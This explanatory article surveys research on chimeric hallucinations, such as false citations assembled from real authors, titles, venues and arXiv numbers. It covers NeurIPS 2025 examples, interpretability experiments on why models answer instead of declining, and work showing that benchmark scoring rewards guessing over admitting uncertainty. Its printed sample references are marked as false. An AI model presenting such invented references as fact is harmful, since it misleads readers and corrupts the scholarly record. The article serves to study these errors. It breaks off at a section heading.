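# Chimeric fabrications by language models, assembled from real names, venues and facts

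## What counts as a fabrication made of real parts

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers usually call hallucinations. A chimeric fabrication, or *chimera*, is a hallucination whose parts are all or mostly real but whose combination matches nothing that exists. For example, a citation may name a real author and a real journal, though the author never published such a paper there. Models also produce chimeric court cases, quotations and biographical facts. Most measurements come from scholarly references, because anyone can check each part of a reference against a database.

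Many such references have reached print. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in Nature, describes a screening of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found 65 with at least one reference to a publication that did not seem to exist. If the rate of 65 in the full sample held everywhere, more than 110,000 of the year's roughly seven million publications would contain such a reference. This rough estimate is probably low, since the sample came from five large publishers with staff and software for checking references.

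### Two references from NeurIPS 2025

In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, published a list of 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main AI conferences. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers with software and had people verify the hits. Goldman (2026) reported the findings in Fortune, in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, and Ansari (2026) later sorted the same 100 references by type of failure in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*. GPTZero inferred the use of a language model from errors that it considers common in machine output and rare in human writing.

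One example is in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025), a study of how language models decide what personal information to disclose. It cites *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a collection of reasoning puzzles for testing language models, written as stories such as murder mysteries. The MuSR paper exists, but much of the reference is wrong.

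| Field | False reference | Real record |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson, Greg Durrett | Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kaj Bostrom, Swarat Chaudhuri, Greg Durrett |
| Title | MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning | The same |
| Venue | EMNLP, a conference on language processing | ICLR, a conference on machine learning |
| Year | 2023 | 2024 (preprint in October 2023) |

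A *record* is a real item with its correct attributes, such as the MuSR paper with its five authors, title, venue and year. Each attribute is a *field*. The *binding* is the link between parts that belong together, and it is wrong in this reference. Kyle Richardson is a real researcher and EMNLP is a real conference, but neither belongs in the MuSR record. Nobody can judge a field on its own, since a year like 2023 is correct for the preprint but wrong for the conference paper.

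Despite its errors, the reference clearly points to the MuSR paper, because the full title is intact. That paper is the reference's *target record*, the real record that the erroneous output distorts. An output that distorts one identifiable real record is a case of *misremembering*. The word comes from human psychology, but here it describes only how an output relates to a record, without implying that a mental event occurred.

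The other reference is harder to classify. It appears in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025), a paper on estimating how uncertain a language model is about its answers. Thirteen of GPTZero's 100 false references come from this paper. This one gives a title about few-shot learning (adapting a model to a task with only a handful of examples) and an arXiv number. arXiv is an online archive of preprints, and each paper in it has a unique number that begins with its year and month.

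The number works, but it leads to *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of methods for prompting language models by Liu, Jiang and colleagues. Shmatko and colleagues found no match for the cited title or authors. The target record may nevertheless be *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021), by Wang, Fang and colleagues, which introduced a method called EFL. The method recasts a classification task as a question of whether one sentence follows from another (entailment).

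| Field | False reference | Paper at the arXiv number | Candidate target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song, Zhilin Zhang | Pengfei Liu and five others | Sinong Wang, Han Fang, Madian Khabsa, Hanzi Mao, Hao Ma |
| Title | Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks | Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict | Entailment as Few-Shot Learner |
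| arXiv number | From July 2021 | The same number | A different number, from April 2021 |
| Subject | Few-shot learning | Prompting, including few-shot learning | Few-shot learning through entailment |

The false reference and the candidate share an acronym, a first author's surname, a year and a subject. The false reference's subtitle also resembles Wang and colleagues' stated aim of having one language model that works across tasks. Park and Cho's method depends on an entailment model, so a paper on entailment would have suited their reference list.

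Most of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Wang is a very common surname in the field, and few-shot learning was a crowded subject in 2021. The acronym EFL could have come from the false title's own opening words, "Efficient few-shot learning". If the model was recalling *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner*, it misremembered the paper badly. If it was not recalling any single record, the reference is a *fabrication*, meaning an output presented as fact for which no single real record can be identified as the thing being recalled.

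That definition depends partly on what the person checking happens to know. Another of GPTZero's entries cited a paper called "Mineclip", supposedly by Mehdi Azabou and others. No title or author list matched, and the arXiv number led to an unrelated paper. The authors who had cited it then supplied the reference they meant: a 2021 preprint with Azabou as first author and a title that begins "Mine your own view". Knowing this, one can see the remains of it in the false version. (Strictly, they reported what they had meant to cite, which need not be the text that shaped the output.)

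Context can also point to a target. Park and Cho's reference list credits "Semantically diverse language generation" to Franz Aichberger, Lily Chen and John Smith, and GPTZero again found no exact match. But in the body of their paper, Park and Cho credit Aichberger and colleagues with a method for steering a model towards answers with different meanings. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) proposes such a method and is very likely the target. The EFL case has no comparable clue to settle it.

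### Four ways of splicing

In Naddaf and Quill's feature, Joe Shockman, chief executive of the reference-checking company Grounded AI, calls such references "Frankenstein" citations. GPTZero uses the term "vibe citing", which covers invented fields as well as recombined ones. The combinations differ in which part is real and what it is joined to, and one reference can contain several.

A common type of chimera joins a real author to an invented title. One NeurIPS paper cites the economist Claudia Goldin for "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" in the American Economic Review. Goldin has published no work with that title, and the volume and page numbers belong to an unrelated article. Naddaf and Quill analyze a subtler example, generated by an AI system during a 2025 study. It credits J. L. Schleider and two co-authors with a review of single-session interventions for mental health.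 Schleider has published on such interventions for teenagers, and the co-authors have published with her. The DOI, a publisher's permanent identifier, doesn't lead to any article, though it begins like the cited journal's real DOIs. So a chimera can mix real parts with merely plausible ones.

The reverse splice puts the wrong authors on a real title. Shmatko and colleagues list a citation of a real paper, "Expectation maximization pseudo labels", and describe all nine of its cited authors as fabricated. Some of the nine, such as Silvio Savarese and Anima Anandkumar, are well-known researchers, but their connection with this paper is false. Another entry on the list instead attributes the real title "Webvoyager" to John Doe and Jane Smith, names that look like placeholders. A purer chimera attributes DeepFM, a method for predicting clicks on advertisements, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba.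 It combines the title of one paper with the authors, venue and year of another, so the reference is false even though every major part is real.

Sometimes the borrowed part is an identifier, as in the EFL reference. This makes checking harder, because the link opens a real paper and, as Ansari points out, a hurried reader may stop there. A borrowed identifier can also appear alongside other borrowed parts. One reference on the list takes most of its authors from one paper on compressing neural networks, its title from a second and its arXiv number from a third. There may be no good way to decide which of the three papers it distorts.

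The remaining kind of splice attaches false content to a real source. Every bibliographic field may be correct, but the text misstates what the source found or decided, as when a chatbot invents a holding for a real court case. Screening like GPTZero's cannot catch this, as Ansari acknowledges, because it checks only whether the reference exists. Counts of false references therefore leave out this kind of chimera.

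### How a language model writes a reference

A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step until it draws a marker for the end. Park and Cho, whose paper contains the EFL reference, give the standard formula for this. The probability of a whole answer *y* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

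p(y | x, θ) = p(y₁ | x, θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, x, θ) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x, θ) × …

Here *x* is the prompt, *y₁*, *y₂* and so on are the tokens in order, and *θ* is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Each factor depends on every token before it. When a reference begins with the authors, the model predicts the title and everything after it partly from those names, even if they are wrong. No step in the loop checks the finished reference against a catalogue. The same loop produces both correct and false references, so the procedure alone cannot explain why a particular reference is false.

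A model's weights get their values from training, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. Liu and colleagues describe such models as modelling the probability of text directly. The weights retain statistical associations, so a given author's name makes some title words more probable and others less, but they contain no list of papers in which to look up who wrote what. *Parametric memory* is what a model can produce from its weights alone, without searching. A famous reference can still come out perfectly this way, because each part makes the others much more likely. A model connected to a search engine can instead copy a record from a page, and its errors may then have other causes.

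### Two kinds of error or one continuum

This account fits two views of how the MuSR and EFL references are related. On the first, misremembering and fabrication are separate kinds of error. A model that misremembers starts from its associations with a particular record and gets some of them wrong, whereas a model that fabricates has no record to draw on and fills the usual form of a reference with likely names and words. On the second view, the model always recombines material, and its outputs differ in how much of that material comes from a single record. The MuSR reference would then take most of its material from one record, an invented paper by John Smith and Jane Doe would take very little, and the EFL reference would fall somewhere between them.

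Ansari concedes that the line between corrupted and wholly invented references blurs when one citation mixes several real and false elements. These ambiguous cases don't show whether misremembering and fabrication are distinct, because they could come from a continuum or from two separate processes whose results look alike in the finished reference. The question is whether the two differ only in degree, or whether they can be separated by how the fields of a reference fail, by the internal signals that precede the errors, or by what the model produces when asked again.

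## How a familiar name leads to an invented title

Suppose someone asks a chatbot without a search engine to name a paper by a certain researcher. The model can decline, or it can answer with a title and perhaps a venue and a year. It produces a chimera only if it answers without the right record to draw on and then fills in details that don't belong together.

### The decision to answer

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns only to continue text. A sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" almost always goes on to name a sport, whoever Batkin is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave this opening to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, without the usual chat formatting, and the model continued with "pickleball". When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, it responded with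 an apology that it could find no record of him. Anthropic had encouraged this behaviour through *fine-tuning*, the further training that shapes how a model responds to users.

Lindsey and colleagues used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, to find what produced the refusal. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, which process the information at each position using many artificial neurons. A single neuron usually has several unrelated functions, which makes it hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the perceptrons, made of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas. An *attribution graph* shows which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model processed one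 prompt.

In the graph for the Batkin question, features that respond to the chat format activate a group that the researchers labelled "can't answer", so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. In the graph for the question about Michael Jordan's sport, features specific to Jordan activate *known-entity features*, which signal that a name is familiar, and related "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

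A graph of a substitute model gives only a hypothesis about the real one. Lindsey and colleagues tested theirs by changing feature activity in Haiku and observing what it wrote. When they boosted the known-entity and known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

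### The Karpathy example

A model can recognize a person's name and still be unable to answer a particular question about them. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous 2012 paper on image recognition by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Karpathy and the paper are both real, but he didn't write it. The model declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors.

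On the Batson question, the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active and the known-answer features were not. When the researchers activated the known-answer features, the model gave a false answer instead of declining, and stronger activation had a stronger effect. On the Karpathy question, several of the features that had responded to Jordan were active, though more weakly. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline. Familiarity with Karpathy's name therefore very likely helped to cause the false reference.

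The experiment explains why the model gave an answer more fully than why it gave that title. Lindsey and colleagues consider the title a reasonable guess, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the ImageNet paper is one of the best-known in that field. But Karpathy was the first author of a 2014 paper, "Large-scale Video Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks", and most of the words in its title also appear in the ImageNet one. The model may have started from its associations with Karpathy's own paper and produced a similar, more famous title. In that case, it misremembered the 2014 paper. If it used only Karpathy's general field, it fabricated an answer from a real title.

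Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The substitute model reproduces the original imperfectly and takes its attention patterns from the original without explaining them, so a graph can miss why information moved from a name to the answer. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an explanation of attention to the graphs, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a way of tracing circuits without a substitute model. The interventions are better evidence than the graphs because they changed what Haiku itself wrote. But they cover only one false reference from one small model, so we can't infer from them how many other false references start this way.

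### Signals of familiarity in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, and in Meta's Llama 3.1. They prompted the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

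The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few active components from a very large set. They scored each component by the fraction of known entities that activated it minus the fraction of unknown ones. The components that best separated known from unknown entities across all four categories were in the model's middle layers. Known entities such as Michael Jordan activated one of these components, and unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" activated another. "Turquoise Submarine" also activated the second component when a prompt presented it as a Beatles song. This small chimera combines a real band with a title one word away from "Yellow Submarine". So a model can have an internal signal that a combination is unfamiliar, at least when the combination appears in the prompt.

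In the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model, boosting the unknown-entity component raised refusals to almost 100% on questions about unknown entities, and removing its influence from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the known-entity component had only a slight effect on the refusal rate, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about a nonexistent basketball player, Wilson Brown. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama. The researchers had found these components in the base model, before fine-tuning, yet the same components controlled refusals in the chat model, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing signal.

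The same signal affects what the model retrieves. Certain units in the attention layers, called heads, move facts about an entity from its name to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known names, and that boosting the unknown-entity component reduces their attention even to a known name. If this also happens with authors, a familiar name would both make an answer more likely and supply more associated material to fill it. This would help explain why an invented paper attributed to a famous researcher is usually about something the researcher works on.

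Ferrando and colleagues count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts about it right, even if most of what the model produces about it is false. A signal that tracks this kind of familiarity therefore can't reliably show whether the model has the one fact the user asked for.

Other internal signals may come closer. In a chat model from the first Gemma generation, the researchers looked for components whose activity just before an answer differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best one separated the two with an AUROC of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In ordinary text, it responds to passages about unknown or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. So the model's internal state contains some sign of an error even when the model goes on to answer. But the test grouped all wrong answers together, so it can't show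 whether misremembering and fabrication produce different signs.

### Filling the fields

Once the model has started a reference, it must supply the fields. For a reference that begins with the author, one can group the token probabilities by field:

P(author, title, venue) = P(author) × P(title | author) × P(venue | author, title)

This equation is true of any probability distribution, and errors arise when the model gets one of the factors wrong. For example, suppose a toy corpus has four equally likely papers by authors A and B, with titles T1 to T3 and venues V1 and V2. Two of the papers share a title.

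Suppose a model learns which titles go with each author and which venues go with each title, but nothing else. It replaces the last factor with P(venue | title). It then assigns (A, T2, V1), a paper that does not exist, a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, because A wrote half of the papers, half of A's papers have the title T2, and half of the papers with that title appeared in V1.

| Reference | Probability in the corpus | Probability in the model |
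|---|---|---|
| (A, T1, V1) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (A, T2, V2) | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (B, T2, V1) | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| (B, T3, V2) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| (A, T2, V1) | 0 | 1/8 |
| (B, T2, V2) | 0 | 1/8 |

The model puts a quarter of its probability on two papers that do not exist. Every adjacent pair of fields in them occurs somewhere in the corpus. A did write a paper called T2, and a paper called T2 did appear in V1. The author and venue also occur together, since A published T1 in V1. Someone who checked any two fields of the false reference would find them in a real record, and would have to check all three at once to find the error.

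These chimeras also have no clear target record. The chimera (A, T2, V1) differs by one field from three of the four real papers, and nothing in it shows which of the three to match it to, so it counts as a fabrication even though changing one field would make it correct.

The errors disappear if the model conditions on all earlier fields. Given A and T2, the only possible venue is V2, and given B and T2 it is V1, so the four real papers get probability 1/4 each and the false ones get 0. A model could also fall between these extremes, giving weight *w* to the prediction from both author and title and 1 − *w* to the prediction from the title alone. The false papers together then receive (1 − *w*)/4, so the rate of chimeras falls steadily as the model makes more use of the author. In this example, one procedure produces both the correct references and the chimeras. The example shows that a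 continuum is possible, though real models may work differently.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in trigram models, an older type that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If "She" and "He" are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. The toy model has the same problem at T2, where it has to choose a venue without using the author.

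Modern language models can use all the earlier text, including the author's name, but they still have to learn what a particular author and title together imply. The training data may contain that combination only a few times, alongside thousands of papers on the same subject from another venue. The more common association can then interfere with the correct one.

### Facts the model never saw

The toy model's training data contained every paper, but a real model's data has gaps. To illustrate the problem, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web.

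| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| Real record | Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

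All three answers combine a real person and a real university with a title that sounds right for a computer scientist. GPT-4o came closest, with the correct university, a year that is off by one, and "Online" in the title. It may have retained part of the record, or it may have inferred the rest from Kalai's other work; the EFL reference raises the same doubt. Llama's answer has little in common with the record beyond the general field.

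Kalai and colleagues' theory deals with a simpler kind of fact, one that follows no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model must have seen it in training. To estimate how often a model will face questions whose answers it never saw, they adapt a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear only once, many similar items are probably missing from the sample altogether. The *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once in training with an answer, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

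err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The next term is small when there is a lot of training data. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the first correction subtracts about half a percentage point and the second about one and a half, so the model's error rate must be at least about 18% minus δ.

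The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability that the model and the training data assign to the responses whose probability under the model is above a threshold. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model could otherwise improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. The bound therefore applies mainly to base models. Fine-tuning can change the calibration, and a fine-tuned model can avoid errors by declining to answer.

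The bound reveals little about chimeras in particular because it counts every wrong answer equally, whether the model changes one word of a real title or invents a whole paper. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Titles are also less arbitrary than birthdays, since an author's field makes some titles far more likely than others, which is why the wrong dissertation titles sound plausible.

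References also tend to be repeated in the training data, since a well-cited paper appears in many bibliographies. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), introduced the problem using the example of references to articles that don't exist. Yet it concluded that its bound gave no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that usually appear more than once, such as publications. False references to well-known papers need another explanation, and a possible one from the toy corpus is that a model can be trained on every record and still fail to learn which parts go together.

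### Why guessing pays

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to decline whenever it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of language models discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a reference right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and declining scores none. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was MuSR, the collection of puzzles that the false reference from NeurIPS was meant to cite.

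They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold *t*, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the guess with a 10% chance of success would lose eight points on average.

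Kalai and colleagues support this argument about incentives with their survey of benchmarks, but they didn't train models under both scoring rules to compare them. Developers can also train a model to decline in some cases, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when asked about Batkin and Batson. Still, the argument helps explain why models answer when they probably shouldn't. It doesn't explain why their guesses contain so many real parts, because a chimera and a random string of words would both score zero.

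### Commitment to the first words

The first words of a reply can determine whether the model will answer. Haiku's refusals begin "I apologize". Its false reference begins "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", and almost any natural continuation of that phrase is a title.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports a similar effect with yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT and GPT-4 committed to "Yes" or "No" in their first token more than 95% of the time. These answers were often wrong, and the models then gave false explanations to support them. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745, but 9677 is prime and 13 × 745 is 9685. The models could recognize such explanations as false in a separate conversation. An earlier mistake can therefore lead a model to make a false statement even when it has the relevant knowledge.

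In longer answers, errors are also more likely after other errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how much more often an unsupported claim follows another unsupported claim than a supported one, using Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. The ratio rose from 1.28 to 2.85 as the models got larger. Hard topics could explain part of this, since every claim about them is likely to be wrong. When the comparison included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims, the ratios fell to between 1.08 and 1.71. Difficulty can also vary within an answer, so it may explain some of the remaining effect. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with Elton John, a wrong answer in that context. A wrong co-author in a reference could similarly make a wrong title more likely.

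However, a model may not settle on words in the order it writes them. In another of their experiments, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet, and found features for "rabbit" active before it began the line that ended with that word. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined. A model might similarly be planning a title before it finishes writing the author's name. Kalai and colleagues also reject the idea that word-by-word generation explains hallucinations, pointing out that people produce one word at a time too. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text.

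The format of a reference gives a model little opportunity to say that it doesn't know the title. In the bibliographies it learns from, a title or a year follows the authors' names, and writers almost never admit that they have forgotten the title. Suppose the model gives the correct title a probability of 2% and spreads the rest over hundreds of plausible alternatives. It still produces a title, and the finished reference looks the same as one whose title had a probability of 98%.

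## How stored facts interfere and produce blends

A model with only a weak association to the right title still has associations with many other titles, names and journals. The words in the prompt and in the reference so far make some of these more likely. If together those words favour a wrong one, the model writes a real title, name or journal in a reference where it doesn't belong.

### Associations that add up

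*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* measures such effects between *subsequences*. A subsequence is a selection of tokens from a text, in their original order but not necessarily next to each other. Let s̃ be a subsequence of the input and õ a subsequence of the output, such as a false name. The association between them is

Ψ(õ, s̃) = log [ P(õ in output | s̃ in input) / P(õ in output) ]

The denominator is the probability that the output contains the name across all realistic inputs. The numerator is the same probability for inputs that contain s̃. Ψ is zero if s̃ makes no difference and positive if s̃ makes the name more likely.

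The paper also proves that, if the subsequences in a prompt s′ occur independently, their associations add up:

log P(õ in output | s′) = log P(õ in output) + Σ Ψ(õ, s̃)

The sum covers every subsequence of the prompt. Adding logarithms means multiplying probabilities, so several weak cues can outweigh a strong one. Suppose a wrong journal has a base probability of 1 in 1,000, the author's name makes it 20 times as likely, and a word in the title makes it 10 times as likely. Its probability is then 20%. The right journal starts at 1 in 10,000, and only the full title affects it, making it 1,000 times as likely. Its probability is then 10%, even though it has the strongest single association.

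The independence assumption isn't realistic, so the equation is a simplified picture of how cues combine. A prompt that contains "born in New York" always contains "New York" too, so the sum counts some evidence twice. The paper shows that a transformer, the standard design for language models, could represent subsequences almost independently, but it doesn't show that trained models do.

In one of the paper's examples, the researchers gave GPT-4o, which had no web access, a link to an arXiv preprint and asked for a summary. The link leads to "Memory Networks", from October 2014, but the model described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a much more famous paper from December 2014. The papers' arXiv numbers begin with the year and month, 1410 and 1412. GPT-4o reads "141" as a single token, so both numbers probably start with the same token.

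To find out which tokens trigger an error, the researchers made 512 variants of a prompt by replacing random tokens with similar ones. They then searched for the subsequence most strongly associated with the false output. There were too many subsequences to test them all, so they started with single tokens, kept the best 20 at each step and extended each by one token. For the Adam error, the search found pieces of the link, including "141". GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when the researchers kept such pieces and replaced the rest of the prompt with gibberish or a sentence about a cat.

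They tested the method more widely on HALoGEN, a benchmark of prompts for studying hallucinations. For each false output, they kept a trigger half as long as the prompt and filled the remaining space in four ways, ranging from random tokens to new sentences written by ChatGPT. The table compares the percentage of these new prompts that reproduced the error with the best result from other ways of finding the important tokens.

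| Model and task | Subsequence tracing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, all tasks | 46.5 | 19.8 |
| Llama 70B, references | 30.1 | 14.7 |
| Olmo 7B, all tasks | 42.5 | 27.5 |
| Olmo 7B, references | 48.4 | 27.4 |

Olmo's training data is public, so the researchers could also measure what fraction of the documents containing a trigger contained the false output. This fraction correlated at 0.72 with how often the trigger reproduced the error. Many of the errors therefore seem to reflect words that occur together in the training data. But half a prompt is a large trigger, and on average it reproduced the error less than half of the time.

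According to the equation, a model should keep giving the same wrong answer if the total association is far stronger for that answer than for the right one. If no answer has a strong association, as with a very obscure fact, the result depends on the random draw and the answers should vary. The two cases may look alike in a single answer, but researchers can tell them apart by asking the question again.

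### The right type of answer from the wrong source

Strong associations alone don't explain why a wrong part is usually of the right type, such as the wrong journal where a journal belongs. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler error of this kind. They put an unrelated statement before each of 27,600 fill-in-the-blank questions about 39 kinds of fact. Using 3,900 statements per question gave about 106 million prompts, which they ran on base models from three open families, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia.

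For example, a model correctly gave French as the original language of the film *A Secret*, but when the prompt began with "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", it answered "Japanese". The answer had to be a language and Honda is from Japan, so "Japanese" fits both. Cheng and colleagues call this *class-based misgeneralization*, in which the model combines an abstract class, here "a language", with a feature of something else in the context and gives a real but wrong member of the class.

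The unrelated statements reduced the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 only from 47.2% to 43.1%, but they changed 38.3% of its answers. Many of the changes probably replaced one wrong answer with another. To isolate the effect of the statement, the researchers checked by hand 500 of the answers that were among a model's top three with the statement but not among its top ten without it. Of these, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the statement, 84.4% belonged to the right class, and 71.0% did both. If the two properties were unrelated, they would occur together about 69% of the time. So the question seems to determine the answer's class while the statement determines the feature, with little interaction between them.

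Occasionally the borrowed feature happens to fit, and the model gives a correct answer for the wrong reason. The same could happen in a reference, so a correct journal or year doesn't prove that the model drew on the right record.

Cheng and colleagues then converted the smaller Llama model's internal state after each of its 32 layers into a ranking of possible next tokens. In one example, "languages" ranked first for most of layers 16 to 23, followed by "English" and, only at the end, "Japanese". Across 2,000 prompts, words for the class generally rose in the ranking first, and specific answers rose later. Where the statement prevailed, its answer overtook the question's answer between layers 17 and 24.

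The researchers also added noise to parts of the prompt and restored individual internal states to see which ones brought an answer back. They found one pathway carrying information from the question and another carrying information from the statement. Both were active whichever answer the model gave, but their relative strength differed. When the researchers blocked attention to the statement at layers 17 and 24, 465 of 1,000 answers that had followed the statement switched to one based on the question. The average probability of the statement's answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked two random layers. Blocking attention to the question switched 225 of 1,000 answers in the other direction.

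This is good evidence that a model can compute a better-supported answer while giving another. The effect was about as common in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. But the tests involved very short answers after deliberately irrelevant statements, whereas the context of a reference is usually relevant. If the same mechanism operates when a model writes a reference, the format would supply the class "journal" and the author's field would supply the feature. The invented Claudia Goldin paper in the American Economic Review would fit this pattern.

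### Frequent facts that displace rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, studied what happens when the competing facts differ in frequency. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The first author is Yi Tay, but the model credited it to Kaplan, first author on a better-known paper about scaling laws.

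Zhang and colleagues call this *knowledge overshadowing*. Suppose that *m* training statements combine some shared words with the distinctive words x_a and have the answer Y_a. Another *n* statements combine the same shared words with x_b and have the answer Y_b. If *m* is larger than *n*, a model may answer Y_a even when the prompt contains x_b. The relative hallucination rate is

R = P(Y_a | shared words, x_b) / P(Y_a | shared words, x_a)

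R is close to 0 if the model separates the two cases well, and it is 1 if the distinctive words make no difference.

The researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of random tokens, which let them control exactly how often each statement appeared. As they raised the ratio P = m/n from 2 to 100, R increased in proportion to the logarithm of P:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

Here α and P_c are constants, so doubling the ratio adds the same amount to R each time, at least within the range Zhang and colleagues tested. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and of the prompt's length relative to its distinctive words. They used these relations to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts written in ordinary language, and were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate.

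The toy model of references invented papers because it ignored the author. A model that ignored x_b would similarly give the frequent answer with probability P/(P + 1), which is 91% when P is 10 and 99% when P is 100. R would therefore barely change between those ratios if a model gave the distinctive words a small but constant weight. Zhang and colleagues measured a steady rise in R, which suggests that the weight falls as the imbalance grows.

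Overshadowing doesn't mean that the model has lost the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues developed a decoding method that hides the overshadowed words from the model, records which answers it then prefers, and subtracts that preference:

log p(y) = log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt with words hidden)

This describes the main case of a slightly longer procedure. On a synthetic test, the method raised Mistral 7B's proportion of exactly correct answers from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. So for more than a quarter of the questions, the model contained the information needed, but ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer.

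The effect of model size is less clear. An earlier paper from the same group, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), also found more overshadowing in larger models. But *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), which trained models on a database of facts, found that larger models hallucinated less when the amount of data stayed the same. These results may be compatible, because the overshadowing experiments measured one kind of error on deliberately unbalanced facts and don't show that larger models produce more chimeras overall.

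### Blends in a Hopfield network

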